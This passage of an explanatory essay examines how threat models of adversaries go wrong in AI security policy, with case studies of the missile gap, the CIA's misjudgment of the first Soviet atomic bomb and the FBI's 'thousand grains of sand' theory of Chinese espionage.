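# Flawed threat models of adversaries in AI security policy: how they form, why they persist and how to check them

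## What a threat model is and how one goes wrong

A threat model is an explicit description of who might attack something, what they want, what they can do and how they would attack. Software engineers write one before releasing a program, and banks write one before opening a branch. Governments use threat models to decide which foreign states to guard against and what to keep from those states, and artificial intelligence (AI) now ranks high among the things they protect. Officials in Washington decide who may buy the most powerful computer chips, and AI companies decide how heavily to protect their systems, based partly on what they think a rival state wants and does. Some threat models that have guided security policy were vivid, widely repeated and wrong, and they persisted despite the evidence against them.

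The technical meaning is narrower. The *threat modeling* entry from NIST, the US standards institute, describes a form of risk assessment that covers both the attacking and the defending side of a particular thing, such as a piece of data, an application or a whole system. In policy, speeches, committee reports and the preambles of regulations contain the same kind of model, but rarely with its parts labelled.

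### Intent, capability and method

Suppose a pharmacy keeps strong painkillers in a back room. Stock has gone missing, and the owner believes that burglars are breaking in at night to steal drugs they can sell. Her belief contains claims about the burglars' intent (they want painkillers to sell), capability (they have the tools and skill to get through the back door) and method (they come at night, through that door, and carry the boxes away).

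Official definitions are similar. The US Department of Homeland Security, whose definitions *Appendix E Glossary* reprints, defines capability as the means to accomplish an objective and attack method as the manner and means of causing harm. It defines an adversary as anyone who carries out harmful activities or "has the intent to conduct detrimental activities", so a person can qualify without any capability. MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, divides the subject differently. *Motivating Organizational Cyber Strategies*, a MITRE paper, distinguishes attackers by intent, scope, timeframe and capabilities, and has each organisation describe the likely methods in its own attack scenarios.

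Evidence for one part of a threat model does little to support the others. A former employee with a grudge but no key has the intent to break in without the capability, while the locksmith across the road could open the door in a minute but has no wish to. In arguments about foreign states, a speaker often shows only that a state wants a technology, and the audience leaves believing that the state can take it by the route the speaker described.

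Some security planning leaves out the adversary. CARVER, a well-known method for ranking attack scenarios, considers how vulnerable the target is and how bad the damage would be, but not whether anyone wants to attack or has the means. Planners who work this way overstate the risk of unlikely attacks, especially those by adversaries with very little capability.

### Estimating what an adversary hides

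The pharmacist can install a camera, but a government usually has no such direct way to learn what another government intends. It asks its intelligence agencies for an intelligence estimate, a formal judgement about something they cannot observe directly. The best-known kind is the American National Intelligence Estimate. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates* ranks it as the most formal level of strategic analysis that US agencies produce, and quotes a participant who insisted that estimates "are not predictions of the future". They are careful judgements about what is likely. *National Intelligence Estimates*, a memo from Harvard's Belfer Center, adds that they usually explain the implications for policymakers as well. Their subjects can be broad. One estimate, whose main judgements appear on ODNI's *National Intelligence Council* page, covers conflict through 2030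 in the "gray zone", meaning hostile acts that stop short of open war.

Analysts have to estimate from fragments because adversaries hide what matters most. Capability tends to leave traces, such as factories, test sites, purchases and published research. Analysts infer intent from speeches, budgets, intercepted messages and behaviour, because it exists only in the minds of a few leaders, who may disagree, bluff or change their plans. They learn about methods mainly from the operations that were detected, which can be badly misleading.

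Suppose 20 clumsy thieves and 20 skilled ones steal from a city's pharmacies over a year, and the police catch half of the clumsy ones and one in 20 of the skilled ones. Every case in the police files is real, but the files describe ten clumsy thieves and only one skilled one. An analyst who takes the files as a fair sample will conclude that clumsy thieves outnumber skilled ones ten to one, when the true numbers are equal.

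Analysts also have to choose which of several readings to present. According to Lin (2012), many feel obliged to present the worst case so that policymakers know the most harm they could face. The worst case is rarely the most likely one. A careful estimate can distinguish the two, but the distinction is easy to lose when an official reduces a long report to a sentence.

### Too high, too low, or wrong about the method

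Foreign policy scholars call the overstatement of a threat "threat inflation". Jane Cramer and A. Trevor Thrall, quoted in the Cato Institute's *High Anxiety*, define it as an attempt by elites to create concern "beyond the scope and urgency that a disinterested analysis would justify". Their definition makes inflation deliberate. Motives are hard to establish, so it is more practical to use the term for any description of a threat as larger or nearer than the available evidence supports, whatever the reason.

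How to correct a flawed threat model depends on why it is flawed. *Alarums and Excursions*, published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank sceptical of military intervention, describes the academic literature as mostly concerned with errors of perception caused by psychological bias, ignorance or intelligence failures. Better intelligence collection and analysis should reduce these errors, but they will not stop an official who understands the analysis and exaggerates the threat anyway.

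People also inflate threats without meaning to. *The Damocles Delusion* used survey experiments to test whether a sense of power changes how threatening other states look. Among Chinese respondents, a sense of power strengthened the effect of their existing beliefs about others' aggressive intentions. Among Americans, it inflated the threat by setting off quick, intuitive thinking, including loss aversion and a feeling of urgency. A 2020 survey of Russian elites fits the pattern. Those who felt that Russian power was rising were more likely to see the United States, Ukraine and NATO as threatening, though such a survey cannot separate cause from effect as cleanly as an experiment can. A government that believes it leads the world in a technology may be prone to the same error, but ministries have procedures that individual survey respondents lack.

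A threat model can also underestimate an adversary. *Meaning of Security* distinguishes feeling secure from being secure, and people can be wrong in either direction. Most passengers on the Titanic believed that the ship could not sink, while people commonly underestimate the safety of commercial flights. Underestimates of an adversary are harder to notice than overestimates, because a year with no detected attacks could mean either that nobody attacked or that nobody saw the attack.

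A threat model can identify the danger correctly but get the adversary's method wrong. In the pharmacy example, suppose the painkillers really are going to people who sell them, but nine boxes in ten leave over the counter on forged prescriptions. The owner is right about the intent and the size of the loss, but she fits steel shutters to the back door. Even if the shutters never fail, they will save only one box in ten, and she has spent money that could have paid for checking prescriptions. If she also searches the bags of customers who linger near the back room, she burdens innocent people without protecting the painkillers.

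### What AI companies have to lose

An adversary can misuse an AI model through the service its developer offers, or steal the model itself. A model such as the one behind a chatbot consists largely of model weights, the numbers, often many billions of them, that computers adjust during training until the model performs well. Training a leading model takes enormous computing power. Copying the weights takes far less, and anyone with a copy can run the model on suitable computers without the developer's consent.

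Distillation gives a developer part of the same value without access to the weights. The developer sends a large number of questions to a stronger model, collects the answers and trains its own model on them, which gives the new model some of the stronger one's ability. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Distilling a competitor's model requires little more than one or many accounts with that competitor.

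Encrypted storage, restricted rooms and staff vetting make a model's weights harder to steal. They do almost nothing against distillation, which a company can only detect or limit by monitoring what its customers ask and how much they ask. An AI company, or a government advising one, can therefore be right that a rival wants its technology and still put most of its effort into the wrong defences.

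### Technology controls

Governments act on such pictures largely through technology controls, which are rules limiting who may buy, use, see or work on a technology.

The oldest and most familiar kind is the export licence, a government's permission to send a listed product abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security licenses advanced chips. How it reviews applications matters as much as the requirement to apply. An exporter should expect a refusal under a "presumption of denial" but has a real chance under case-by-case review. In January 2026, the bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved exports to China and Macau of Nvidia's H200 chip, its equivalents and certain less advanced chips from presumed denial to case-by-case review.

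In personnel screening, an employer or agency checks someone's background, contacts or nationality before giving them access to a technology. Export law can also apply to people. When a US company shows controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's country, called a "deemed export".

Limits on access to computing are newer. A company in China does not need to import chips if it can rent time on chips in another country. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that supplies significant computing power to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The law firm Morrison Foerster's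 guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chips' combined calculating power, and says the Bureau adds this up across linked data centres. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media, are exempt.

The Bureau's threat model is mostly a claim about capability. Officials argue that access to so much computing power could produce AI models that help with weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage, the theft of algorithms and disinformation. The method, renting through third countries, is specific enough to investigate. Intent receives less attention because the requirement depends on where a company has its headquarters, which a regulator can look up without having to infer what the company intends.

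Officials have also changed their minds about what needs to be controlled. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule*, issued in January 2025, would have introduced worldwide licensing for advanced chips and export controls on certain model weights. In May 2025, under a new administration, the Bureau announced it would not enforce the rule. The November 2026 rule removed most of it, including, according to Morrison Foerster, the export category for model weights.

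### AGI and the language of a race

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Definitions vary, and a forecast of AGI means little without one. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) define AGI more strictly, as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. They use "superintelligence" for AI that would far exceed that level. They find that many people now expect AGI within a decade and that a few writers believe it is already here.

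US government terminology is another source of confusion. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence" (Stanciuc 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). The legal definition stayed the same. The "advanced SI semiconductors" in the November chip rule are ordinary AI chips, and the term is not evidence about how close anyone is to superintelligence as Rendall and colleagues define it.

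Race framing means describing AI development as a contest between states that one side wins and the other loses. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) notes that the title of the federal government's AI Action Plan includes "Winning the Race". Politicians also use the framing in domestic debates, often to argue against regulation. Announcing a Senate hearing in 2025, Senator Ted Cruz argued that the United States should beat China by out-innovating it and should spare AI developers "European-style regulations" (statement reproduced in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, 2025).

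The slogan implies that China is also trying to reach AGI first, which critics dispute. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the objection that "A race needs at least two competitors trying to win", whose proponents think the existing race to AGI is mainly between American companies. Rendall and colleagues also judge that China does not yet appear intent on racing to superintelligence. The critics could be wrong about China's plans, and the two countries could compete hard over chips and commercial products without either racing towards AGI.

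A state that wrongly believes its rival is racing may start to race itself and so provoke a real race, whereas a pharmacist who wrongly suspects a gang of night burglars does not create the gang. Rendall and colleagues warn that Washington could provoke the contest it fears in this way. Evidence that arrives after the race has begun will seem to confirm the original belief.

### How a flawed picture hardens

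Flawed threat models tend to develop in a recognisable order. The evidence is thin at the start. In the pharmacy, it is a scratched lock and a stock count that does not add up. Then somebody connects these fragments with a story about a night gang, which is easier to remember than the evidence and spreads more easily round the neighbourhood. The story becomes the basis for a rule, and the owner fits shutters, forbids staff to stay after dark and hires a guard. By this stage the model is difficult to correct, because almost any result seems to fit it. The owner can take continued losses as a sign that the gang is getting better, or an end to the losses as a sign that the shutters worked.

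Accurate threat models can go through the same stages, since real dangers also begin with a few ambiguous signs and acquire nicknames. The stages are easiest to follow in the "thousand grains of sand" theory, which held that China spies mainly through masses of amateurs who each bring home a little information.

A rule also affects what evidence is collected afterwards. The guard watches the back door at night, so the incidents he records happen there at night. Investigators ordered to look for one kind of offender will mostly find that kind, and their files will then appear to show that the orders were correct. It is easier to ask what would count against a threat model, and by what date, before anyone's budget or job depends on the answer.

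## How an estimate outruns its evidence: the missile gap

Between 1957 and 1961 much of Washington believed that the Soviet Union was pulling far ahead of the United States in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which can carry nuclear warheads. Politicians called this the "missile gap". In February 1960 US intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviets would have 140 to 200 ICBMs on launchers by mid-1961, but the true number was four. The government has since declassified the estimates, including the footnotes in which agencies disagreed, so outsiders can see what the analysts knew when they chose each number.

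### Where the number 500 came from

The missile forecasts grew out of an earlier mistake about bombers, according to a chapter by the journalist Fred Kaplan reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*. In July 1955 American attachés watching an air display in Moscow counted 28 Bison bombers. Air Force Intelligence guessed that the Soviets had built about twice that number. Its analysts worked out the floor space of the one factory that made Bisons, then assumed that it had two shifts of workers, that efficiency would rise and that a second factory would open. They concluded that the Soviets could have about 500 long-range bombers by the early 1960s. American targeting studies had also found that the Soviets would need roughly 500 bombers to destroy the most important targets in the United States. The two figures seemed to support each other, although nobody had seen the second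 factory or any plan for 500 bombers.

Edward Proctor, who ran a CIA group studying the Soviet economy, noticed that the tail numbers in photographs of Bison bombers ended in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 or 30 to 34, but never in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The factory was evidently making the planes in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force had assumed, so output was about half the official figure. The CIA and the Air Force were still arguing when the Soviets launched Sputnik in October 1957. The agencies then dropped the high bomber forecast. In Kaplan's account, Air Force Intelligence kept the figure of 500 and changed "bombers" to "ICBMs". The first estimate of a huge Soviet missile force, in November 1957, forecast 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier if Moscow ran a crash programme.

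### What analysts could see

The Soviet Union let few foreigners travel and kept its missile programme secret, and for most of the 1950s Western agencies had no spy with access to it. They had radar in Turkey, intercepted signals from test flights and, from 1956, photographs from the U-2, an American spy plane that flew too high for Soviet fighters to reach. The Soviet Union announced its first successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957, five weeks before Sputnik. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, then boasted repeatedly about the country's missiles. In February 1959 he said that it had "organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles", and a CIA paper that June accepted the claim as fact.

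The agencies had little evidence for their August 1958 estimate, NIE 11-5-58, *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles* (published by the State Department's Office of the Historian). They reported at least four and possibly six ICBM test flights in a year. They believed that Soviet planners wanted a sizeable force as early as practicable, but admitted that they had "no direct evidence" of preparations to produce or deploy it. They based their projection on estimated capacity: if the Soviets produced missiles, built launch sites and trained troops at the rate the agencies thought possible, they could have 100 ICBMs in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or, at the latest, 1962.

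A footnote explained that the drafters had "selected arbitrarily" the figures of 100 and 500 to give some measure of Soviet capacity, not to estimate what the Soviets would need or stockpile. An official who remembered only "500 by 1961 or 1962" would mistake a statement about capability for a forecast.

### From capacity to forecast

The test flights soon gave analysts reason to doubt the larger figures. In November 1958, when the Soviets had flown ten ICBM tests, a panel of outside experts advising the CIA expected 20 to 30 more by the following July. By August 1959 the Soviets had flown only 15 more. The panel concluded that the programme was moving at a "deliberate" pace rather than as a crash effort, but it still thought the Soviets might deploy 400 to 500 missiles by late 1962.

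In February 1960 the agencies approved the next major estimate, *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (NIE 11-8-59). It was meant to describe what the Soviets would probably do, but its drafters had no direct evidence of that, so they calculated what the Soviets would need. They judged that with 400 to 500 ICBMs on launchers in mid-1961, the Soviets could be very confident of severely damaging the air bases of the Strategic Air Command (SAC), the American nuclear bomber force. The drafters saw no sign of the crash programme that this would require, so they forecast a smaller force, large enough to deter the United States and to strike first if war seemed imminent. Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter, two CIA analysts who later wrote an internal history, found that the low end of the forecast matched the output of one factory and the high end that of two.

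The Air Force dissented. Its intelligence chief believed that the Soviets wanted "decisive military superiority" and would have 640 ICBMs on launchers by mid-1963. He disagreed with the other agencies mostly about Soviet intent, which photographs of factories could not settle.

By August 1960 the agencies had re-examined all their evidence and still could not identify any operational launch site. A working group had checked about 95 suspected locations and confirmed only the test range at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan. Yet in NIE 11-8-60, *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, the CIA's director forecast 400 launchers for mid-1963, the Air Force 700, and the Army and Navy 200. The agencies also conceded that their calculations of what the Soviets needed varied too much with the assumptions to be a reliable guide.

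The central question was how much weight to give the failure to find the expected missile sites, and it came up again in 2002, when American agencies estimated Iraq's weapons. Large parts of the Soviet Union had never been photographed, so the sites might be in places where no plane had flown. Roland Inlow, Proctor's deputy, used the experience of American missile contractors to try to work out what a large programme would look like. He concluded that it would need hundreds of thousands of construction workers, perhaps 500,000, and many factories, and would be very hard to hide. The Army's intelligence chief made a similar point in a footnote, warning that rejecting negative evidence as insufficient "leads to unrealistic over-estimation".

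### Who repeated the high figures

A large Soviet missile force would justify a large American one, and so a bigger share of the defence budget for the Air Force. Intelligence officers at Strategic Air Command (SAC) made the most extreme claims, telling audiences that the Soviets were hiding ICBMs in barn silos and medieval monasteries.

Contractors and politicians carried the figures further. In the summer of 1958 Thomas Lanphier, who worked for Convair, the maker of America's first ICBM, the Atlas, told Stuart Symington, a Democratic senator and former Air Force secretary, that the CIA was undercounting Soviet tests. Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, ordered a check, which found nothing to support the claim. The investigators suspected that Lanphier's sources had included tests of shorter-range missiles. Lanphier was right that a count of six Soviet tests did not fit a forecast of 100 missiles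 ready within two years, since Convair needed at least 20 test flights before it could call a missile reliable. He concluded that the CIA had missed tests, but the error was in the forecast.

John F. Kennedy, then a senator preparing to run for president, warned that the Soviets would soon be outproducing the United States "two or three to one in the field of missiles", words that Asia Times dates to 1958. He and Symington had heard the Air Force's figures but did not know about the U-2 flights or how sharply the agencies disagreed. President Eisenhower knew about both, and he had also asked an aide to find out what had happened to the bomber gap. The answer made him sceptical of the missile gap, but he could not explain why in public without revealing secret sources.

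Researchers at RAND, a think tank that worked for the Air Force, were misled even though they tested their conclusions against what they took to be cautious assumptions, such as a Soviet attack with 150 or 250 missiles. After 1958 the CIA stopped sending its estimates to outside firms, so RAND received only the Air Force's version and did not know that some agencies expected about 50 missiles.

Self-interest explains much of the spread between the forecasts, but not why all of them were too high. The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money, so they had reason to prefer a small Soviet force. Yet according to the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), even these two services had forecast 50 launchers for mid-1961, more than 12 times the true number. The CIA had forecast 150.

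### Satellite photographs and the final count

In May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down a U-2 and captured its pilot, which ended the flights over Soviet territory. That August, the secret satellite programme CORONA returned its first usable film after 13 failed or incomplete attempts. The pictures were less sharp than the U-2's, but one mission covered more Soviet territory than all 24 U-2 flights together.

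To show that there were few missiles, analysts had to search almost everywhere missiles could be. They knew what to look for because deployed launch sites closely resembled those at the test range. As coverage grew, one suspected site after another turned out to be something else. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, also told his handlers in the spring of 1961 that the missile gap was a hoax, though he warned that the Soviets would eventually have many missiles.

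By May 1961 the CIA had cut its estimate to 50 to 100 launchers. In September the agencies made a "sharp downward revision" to between 10 and 25 in NIE 11-8/1-61, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). They had good coverage of just over half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be, so the upper figure allowed for sites they had not found. The Air Force dissented, estimating about 50.

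Parkinson and Potter set the February 1960 forecasts beside the launchers that later analysis established. The September 1961 figures are added for comparison.

| Date | Agencies' forecast, February 1960 | Air Force forecast, February 1960 | Agencies' estimate, September 1961 | Launchers later counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 35 | 35 | – | 4 |
| Mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 10–25 (September) | 4 |
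| Mid-1962 | 250–350 | 385 | – | 38 |
| Mid-1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 75–125 | 91 |

The four launchers of 1961 were at Plesetsk in northern Russia. RussianSpaceWeb, a website on the history of the Soviet rocket programme, counts six by including two pads at the test range. By either count, the agencies had overestimated the number by a factor of at least 20.

The September estimate concluded that in about 1958 Soviet leaders had chosen to deploy only a few of their first ICBMs and wait for a better model. The first type, which the Americans called the SS-6, was powerful and reliable, but its super-cold fuel could not stay in the missile for long and each site needed an enormous amount of equipment. The Soviets kept testing it, and American analysts, unaware of this decision, took the tests as their best evidence that a large deployment was coming.

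The same satellite pictures also supported the agencies' estimate of 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within reach of Western Europe. Analysts had expected these missiles to be in mobile units, but the pictures showed them at fixed sites. Soviet missiles put cities and bases in Europe in much more danger than those in the United States, a difference that the argument over ICBMs had tended to obscure.

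### American missiles already under way

By the time the estimate fell, the United States had spent four years responding to the higher one. Bird and Bird write that the Soviet successes of 1957 prompted Washington to start or speed up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. The first Atlas unit entered service in 1959. The Navy was building Polaris submarines, each able to fire 16 nuclear missiles from under water, and the Air Force was developing the Minuteman, an ICBM for underground silos. SAC had begun to spread its bombers over more bases and keep some in the air. By 1961, and probably as early as 1959, the United States had more ICBMs than the Soviet Union.

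Military planners kept asking for larger nuclear forces. General Curtis LeMay, the Air Force chief of staff, submitted his recommendations for the nuclear forces of 1963 to 1967 on 18 September 1961, according to the Office of the Historian's list of documents for *September 1961*, three days before the agencies issued their new estimate. General Thomas Power, who commanded SAC, wanted some 10,000 Minutemen, ten times the number eventually built, as Gresham recounts in an article for Warfare History Network. The revised estimate did give the Kennedy administration a firmer basis for its defence purchases in 1962 and 1963. It is harder to say how many missiles the United States built because of the missile gap, since the Atlas programme began before Sputnik and the government had other reasons to want weapons that could survive a first strike.

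### Why a fuller story can seem likelier

The forecasts came with a story in which the Soviets wanted to dominate the world, needed several hundred missiles to destroy America's bombers, were building them in factories nobody had seen, and would then threaten or attack. Each step gave a reason for the next, but each added step made the whole story less probable because all of them had to be true.

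In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published an experiment on this kind of reasoning. They had surveyed 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, most of them professional analysts in industry, universities or research institutes. One group judged the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group judged the probability that the Soviets would invade Poland and that Washington and Moscow would then suspend relations in the same year. Participants chose from nine values, from less than 0.01% to 50% or more.

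An invasion and a suspension of relations can't be more probable together than the suspension alone, because the suspension happens whenever both do. The forecasters nevertheless gave the combination an average probability of 0.47% and the suspension alone 0.14%. (Both are geometric means, which reduce the influence of a few very high answers.) Similar questions produced smaller differences. A 30% fall in American oil consumption was rated 0.22% likely on its own and 0.36% likely when combined with a dramatic rise in oil prices. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy.

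One objection to the result is that people who read only about a suspension might take it to mean a suspension without an invasion. *Conjunction Fallacy*, an online essay about the experiment, answers that each group saw just one of the two statements, so neither could have read its own as excluding the other. A better objection is that the mention of Poland reminded the second group of a plausible route to a crisis that the first group may not have considered. In that case, the first group's estimate may have been too low. Because no participant judged both statements, the experiment can't show whether the first group's estimate was too low or the second group's was too high.

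The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that the fallacy largely disappears when researchers ask about frequencies instead of probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman's own paper partly supports him. They asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one. About 65% gave the second group a higher figure, which is impossible. When they asked how many of 100 men fell into each group, the error rate dropped to 25%, and to 11% when students also estimated how many of the men were over 55. In *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, Collins sympathises with Gigerenzer's research programme but much less with his attempt to discredit the original findings.

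The frequency result suggests a remedy for questions that come in large numbers, such as how many of 100 suspected sites will contain missiles. It helps less with a single event like a Soviet attack. Tversky and Kahneman also said that they had designed their problems to produce the error, so their figures do not show how common it is in ordinary work. Nobody tested the analysts of 1958 for the error, but it is a plausible reason why a forecast backed by a detailed account of Soviet aims persuaded people who had seen almost no missiles.

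### The opposite error: the first Soviet atomic bomb

A decade earlier, American intelligence had made a large mistake in the other direction, underestimating how soon the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. Five days before, the CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates had circulated its standing judgement that the earliest possible date was mid-1950 and the most probable was mid-1953. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) shows that the office had started closer to the truth, putting the first bomb between 1950 and 1953 in October 1946, and that each later review leaned further towards 1953.

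The analysts had very little direct evidence and measured Soviet progress against the American timetable. A report of June 1947 assumed that the Soviets had at most a small trial reactor, the stage the United States had reached in December 1942, 31 months before it tested a bomb. The report added 31 months to June 1947 and treated the result, January 1950, as the earliest possible date in the worst case. The Soviets tested their first bomb in August 1949, about four months before that date and nearly four years before the report's "most probable" date of 1953.

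Uranium explains most of the difference. American and British officials had bought up the best ore abroad, and prewar geological surveys suggested that the Soviets had little of their own. The analysts treated these surveys as fact. But the Soviets were mining poorer but usable deposits in the Urals, and the West had no direct evidence of them.

The analysts did have indirect evidence. In late 1946 a chemical engineer at a plant near Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that it was producing very pure calcium, a metal used to extract uranium from ore. By January 1947 the plant was shipping 30 tons a month, while the whole United States made three to five tons a year. Shipping papers later showed calcium going to a Soviet uranium works, and wartime aerial photographs supported the figures for the plant's output. That much calcium could yield about 60 tons of uranium metal a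 month. The analysts saw that this implied two large reactors, but they concluded from the geological surveys that the Soviets could not have enough ore to run them, instead of asking whether the surveys were wrong.

Henry Lowenhaupt, a CIA scientist at the time, blamed hubris. Steury suggests that the analysts, mostly physicists and engineers, distrusted reports from spies because they were used to hard data. The office also paid little attention to the bomb, and none of the roughly 80 estimates it wrote between 1946 and 1949 was devoted to the Soviet atomic programme. Scholars still disagree about the deeper cause. In the Texas National Security Review's *Book Review Roundtable*, Joshua Rovner rejects the view that scattered agencies were the main obstacle and puts more blame on barriers that prevented scientists outside government from contributing.

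The analysts also underestimated Soviet espionage. According to Burr's *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949*, they did not yet know how deeply Soviet spies had penetrated the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the American bomb. The National Security Archive estimates that spying saved the Soviets a year or two. That is enough to account for the ten-month error in the CIA's earliest date, but only about half of the error in its most probable date. The analysts had considered spying but concluded that the shortage of good ore would cancel out whatever the Soviets learned. Soviet scientists also had help from captured German specialists, and they knew from the start that a bomb could work, which the Americans had spent years finding out.

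The same office did much better on Soviet intent. It argued through the late 1940s that Moscow's threatening moves were unlikely to lead to an attack on the West, an unpopular view that later research has supported. This judgement may have made the capability seem less urgent to study.

The government still found out about the test within weeks. The Air Force, the Atomic Energy Commission and scientific intelligence staff had set up a network to detect the physical traces of a nuclear explosion, and the network did not depend on anyone predicting the right year. President Truman announced the Soviet test in September 1949, almost four years before the date the CIA had forecast.

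## The "thousand grains of sand" theory of Chinese espionage

From the 1980s, American officials often compared Chinese espionage to people collecting sand on a beach, and this view lasted far longer than belief in the missile gap. American agencies settled the argument over Soviet missiles by photographing the places where missiles could be, but satellites cannot photograph a network of informers.

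### The beach story and its claims

In a 1987 speech, James Geer, the FBI's assistant director for intelligence, compared Soviet and Chinese spies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Acquiesced in China Spying, Record Shows*. If a grain of sand were a piece of information, he said, the Soviets would land men in wetsuits from a submarine at night, fill a bucket and slip away. The Chinese would send 100,000 bathers in broad daylight, and each would carry home one grain. Other officials told the story with 1,000 bathers or 500 picnickers, and none of these numbers came from a count. Mattis (2015), in *A Guide to Chinese Intelligence Operations*, gives a version in which a thousand tourists go home, shake out their towels and end up "knowing more about the sand than anyone else".

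Intelligence officers and journalists called this the "grains of sand", "mosaic" or "vacuum cleaner" theory. It combines five claims about method:

- China collects mainly through amateurs, such as students, scientists and business people.
- It recruits almost entirely among people of Chinese descent.
- It appeals to their feeling for China, and does not pay or blackmail them.
- It avoids the ordinary techniques of spying, such as secret meetings, couriers and dead drops (hidden places where one person leaves documents or money for another).
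- The Chinese language does not distinguish "intelligence" from "information", so collectors gather whatever they can find.

Paul Moore, the FBI's chief China analyst for more than 20 years, did most to popularise the theory. In Salon's *Espionage without evidence* (1999) he described how Chinese scientists drew "small bits and pieces of information" out of American colleagues at conferences, or after a long day and a few drinks. They rarely asked for a classified document, and the American might never realise that he had helped. Moore thought that China approached Chinese Americans because they were easier to meet and befriend, not because they were more likely to agree, a distinction that later versions of the theory often lost.

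He concluded that this kind of espionage left too little evidence for successful investigations or prosecutions. If he was right, the FBI should have expected to find little evidence, so no failed investigation could count against his theory.

### Explaining Chinese advances by theft

The FBI suspected scientists of Chinese descent long before anyone told the beach story. Eleven days after China tested a hydrogen bomb in 1967, the FBI director's office sent field offices a memo, which the journalist Mara Hvistendahl obtained for The Intercept's *The FBI's China Obsession*. The memo's writer noted that the test had come "far ahead of the time the Western intelligence community anticipated" and inferred that covert collection was "undoubtedly going on".

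An unexpectedly early test could also mean that the forecast was wrong. The Soviet Union had given China critical help with nuclear weapons before the two countries fell out in 1960, and China had skilled scientists of its own. One of them was Tsien Hsue-shen, a rocket scientist who had helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. After the FBI questioned him about Communist Party membership in 1950, the US military revoked his security clearance. The government kept him under surveillance for five years and then let him leave for China, which gained one of the best US weapons scientists for its missile work without any spying.

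Theft is sometimes the right explanation, and it partly explains the first Soviet atomic bomb. In that case, identified spies and documents provided the evidence. In 1967 the FBI had no such evidence and was relying only on its own surprise.

The FBI nevertheless used the inference to justify a programme called "Chinese Communist Contacts with Scientists in the U.S.", which ran until at least 1978. Headquarters believed that about 4,000 ethnic Chinese scientists with advanced degrees, including American citizens, worked in the country, and planned to add five a week to a card index. At that rate the index would have taken 15 years to complete. The New York office opened as many as 200 files on students. Headquarters suggested finding names in the membership records of an association that had disbanded 17 years earlier. Moore later explained that the China squad's agents had no Chinese diplomats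 to watch and "had to do something".

Harry Sheng, an engineer for a defence contractor in Michigan, had fought against Mao's army as a Nationalist marine. In 1973 he visited his sick mother in China. Agents questioned him about the trip, his employer laid him off in 1975, and two other defence firms withdrew job offers. He never held a permanent job in his field again. The FBI's Detroit office eventually recorded in a memo that he posed no security risk.

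In 1995 a defector brought documents showing that China knew something about the W88, an advanced American nuclear warhead. Officials concluded that China must have stolen the information from Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, and looked for a suspect among the laboratory's ethnic Chinese staff. The FBI stated in an affidavit that Chinese intelligence operations "virtually always target overseas ethnic Chinese". Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist, spent most of a year in solitary confinement before he pleaded guilty to one of 59 charges, mishandling classified information. He later won a $1.6 million settlement from the government and five media organisations.

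Moore thought that the investigators had misunderstood how China worked. He told Salon that he could not imagine Chinese spymasters asking a scientist to download classified files, because doing so would be too risky. The theory directed suspicion at people like Lee, even though its leading exponent thought that the crime in question did not fit it.

China did obtain some American nuclear secrets. In 1997 a physicist named Peter Lee pleaded guilty to passing classified information to Chinese scientists. His case fits the theory unusually well. While Lee was on a visit in 1985, a Chinese weapons scientist came to his hotel room, told him that China was a poor country and asked for help. The next day Lee answered a group's questions for two hours. He later said he had wanted to bring Chinese science closer to the American level.

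### How one FBI story spread

Mattis traces the metaphor to the 1980s, when the FBI noticed many Chinese nationals collecting seemingly random information without much direction. Chinese officials approached many of them after they returned home. These observations were real, and FBI agents had practical reasons to dwell on them. Douglas Paal, who worked on China policy in the Reagan and Bush administrations, told the Los Angeles Times that agents could follow 20 Soviet officials in and out of an embassy, but had far more people to watch with China because its contacts were looser.

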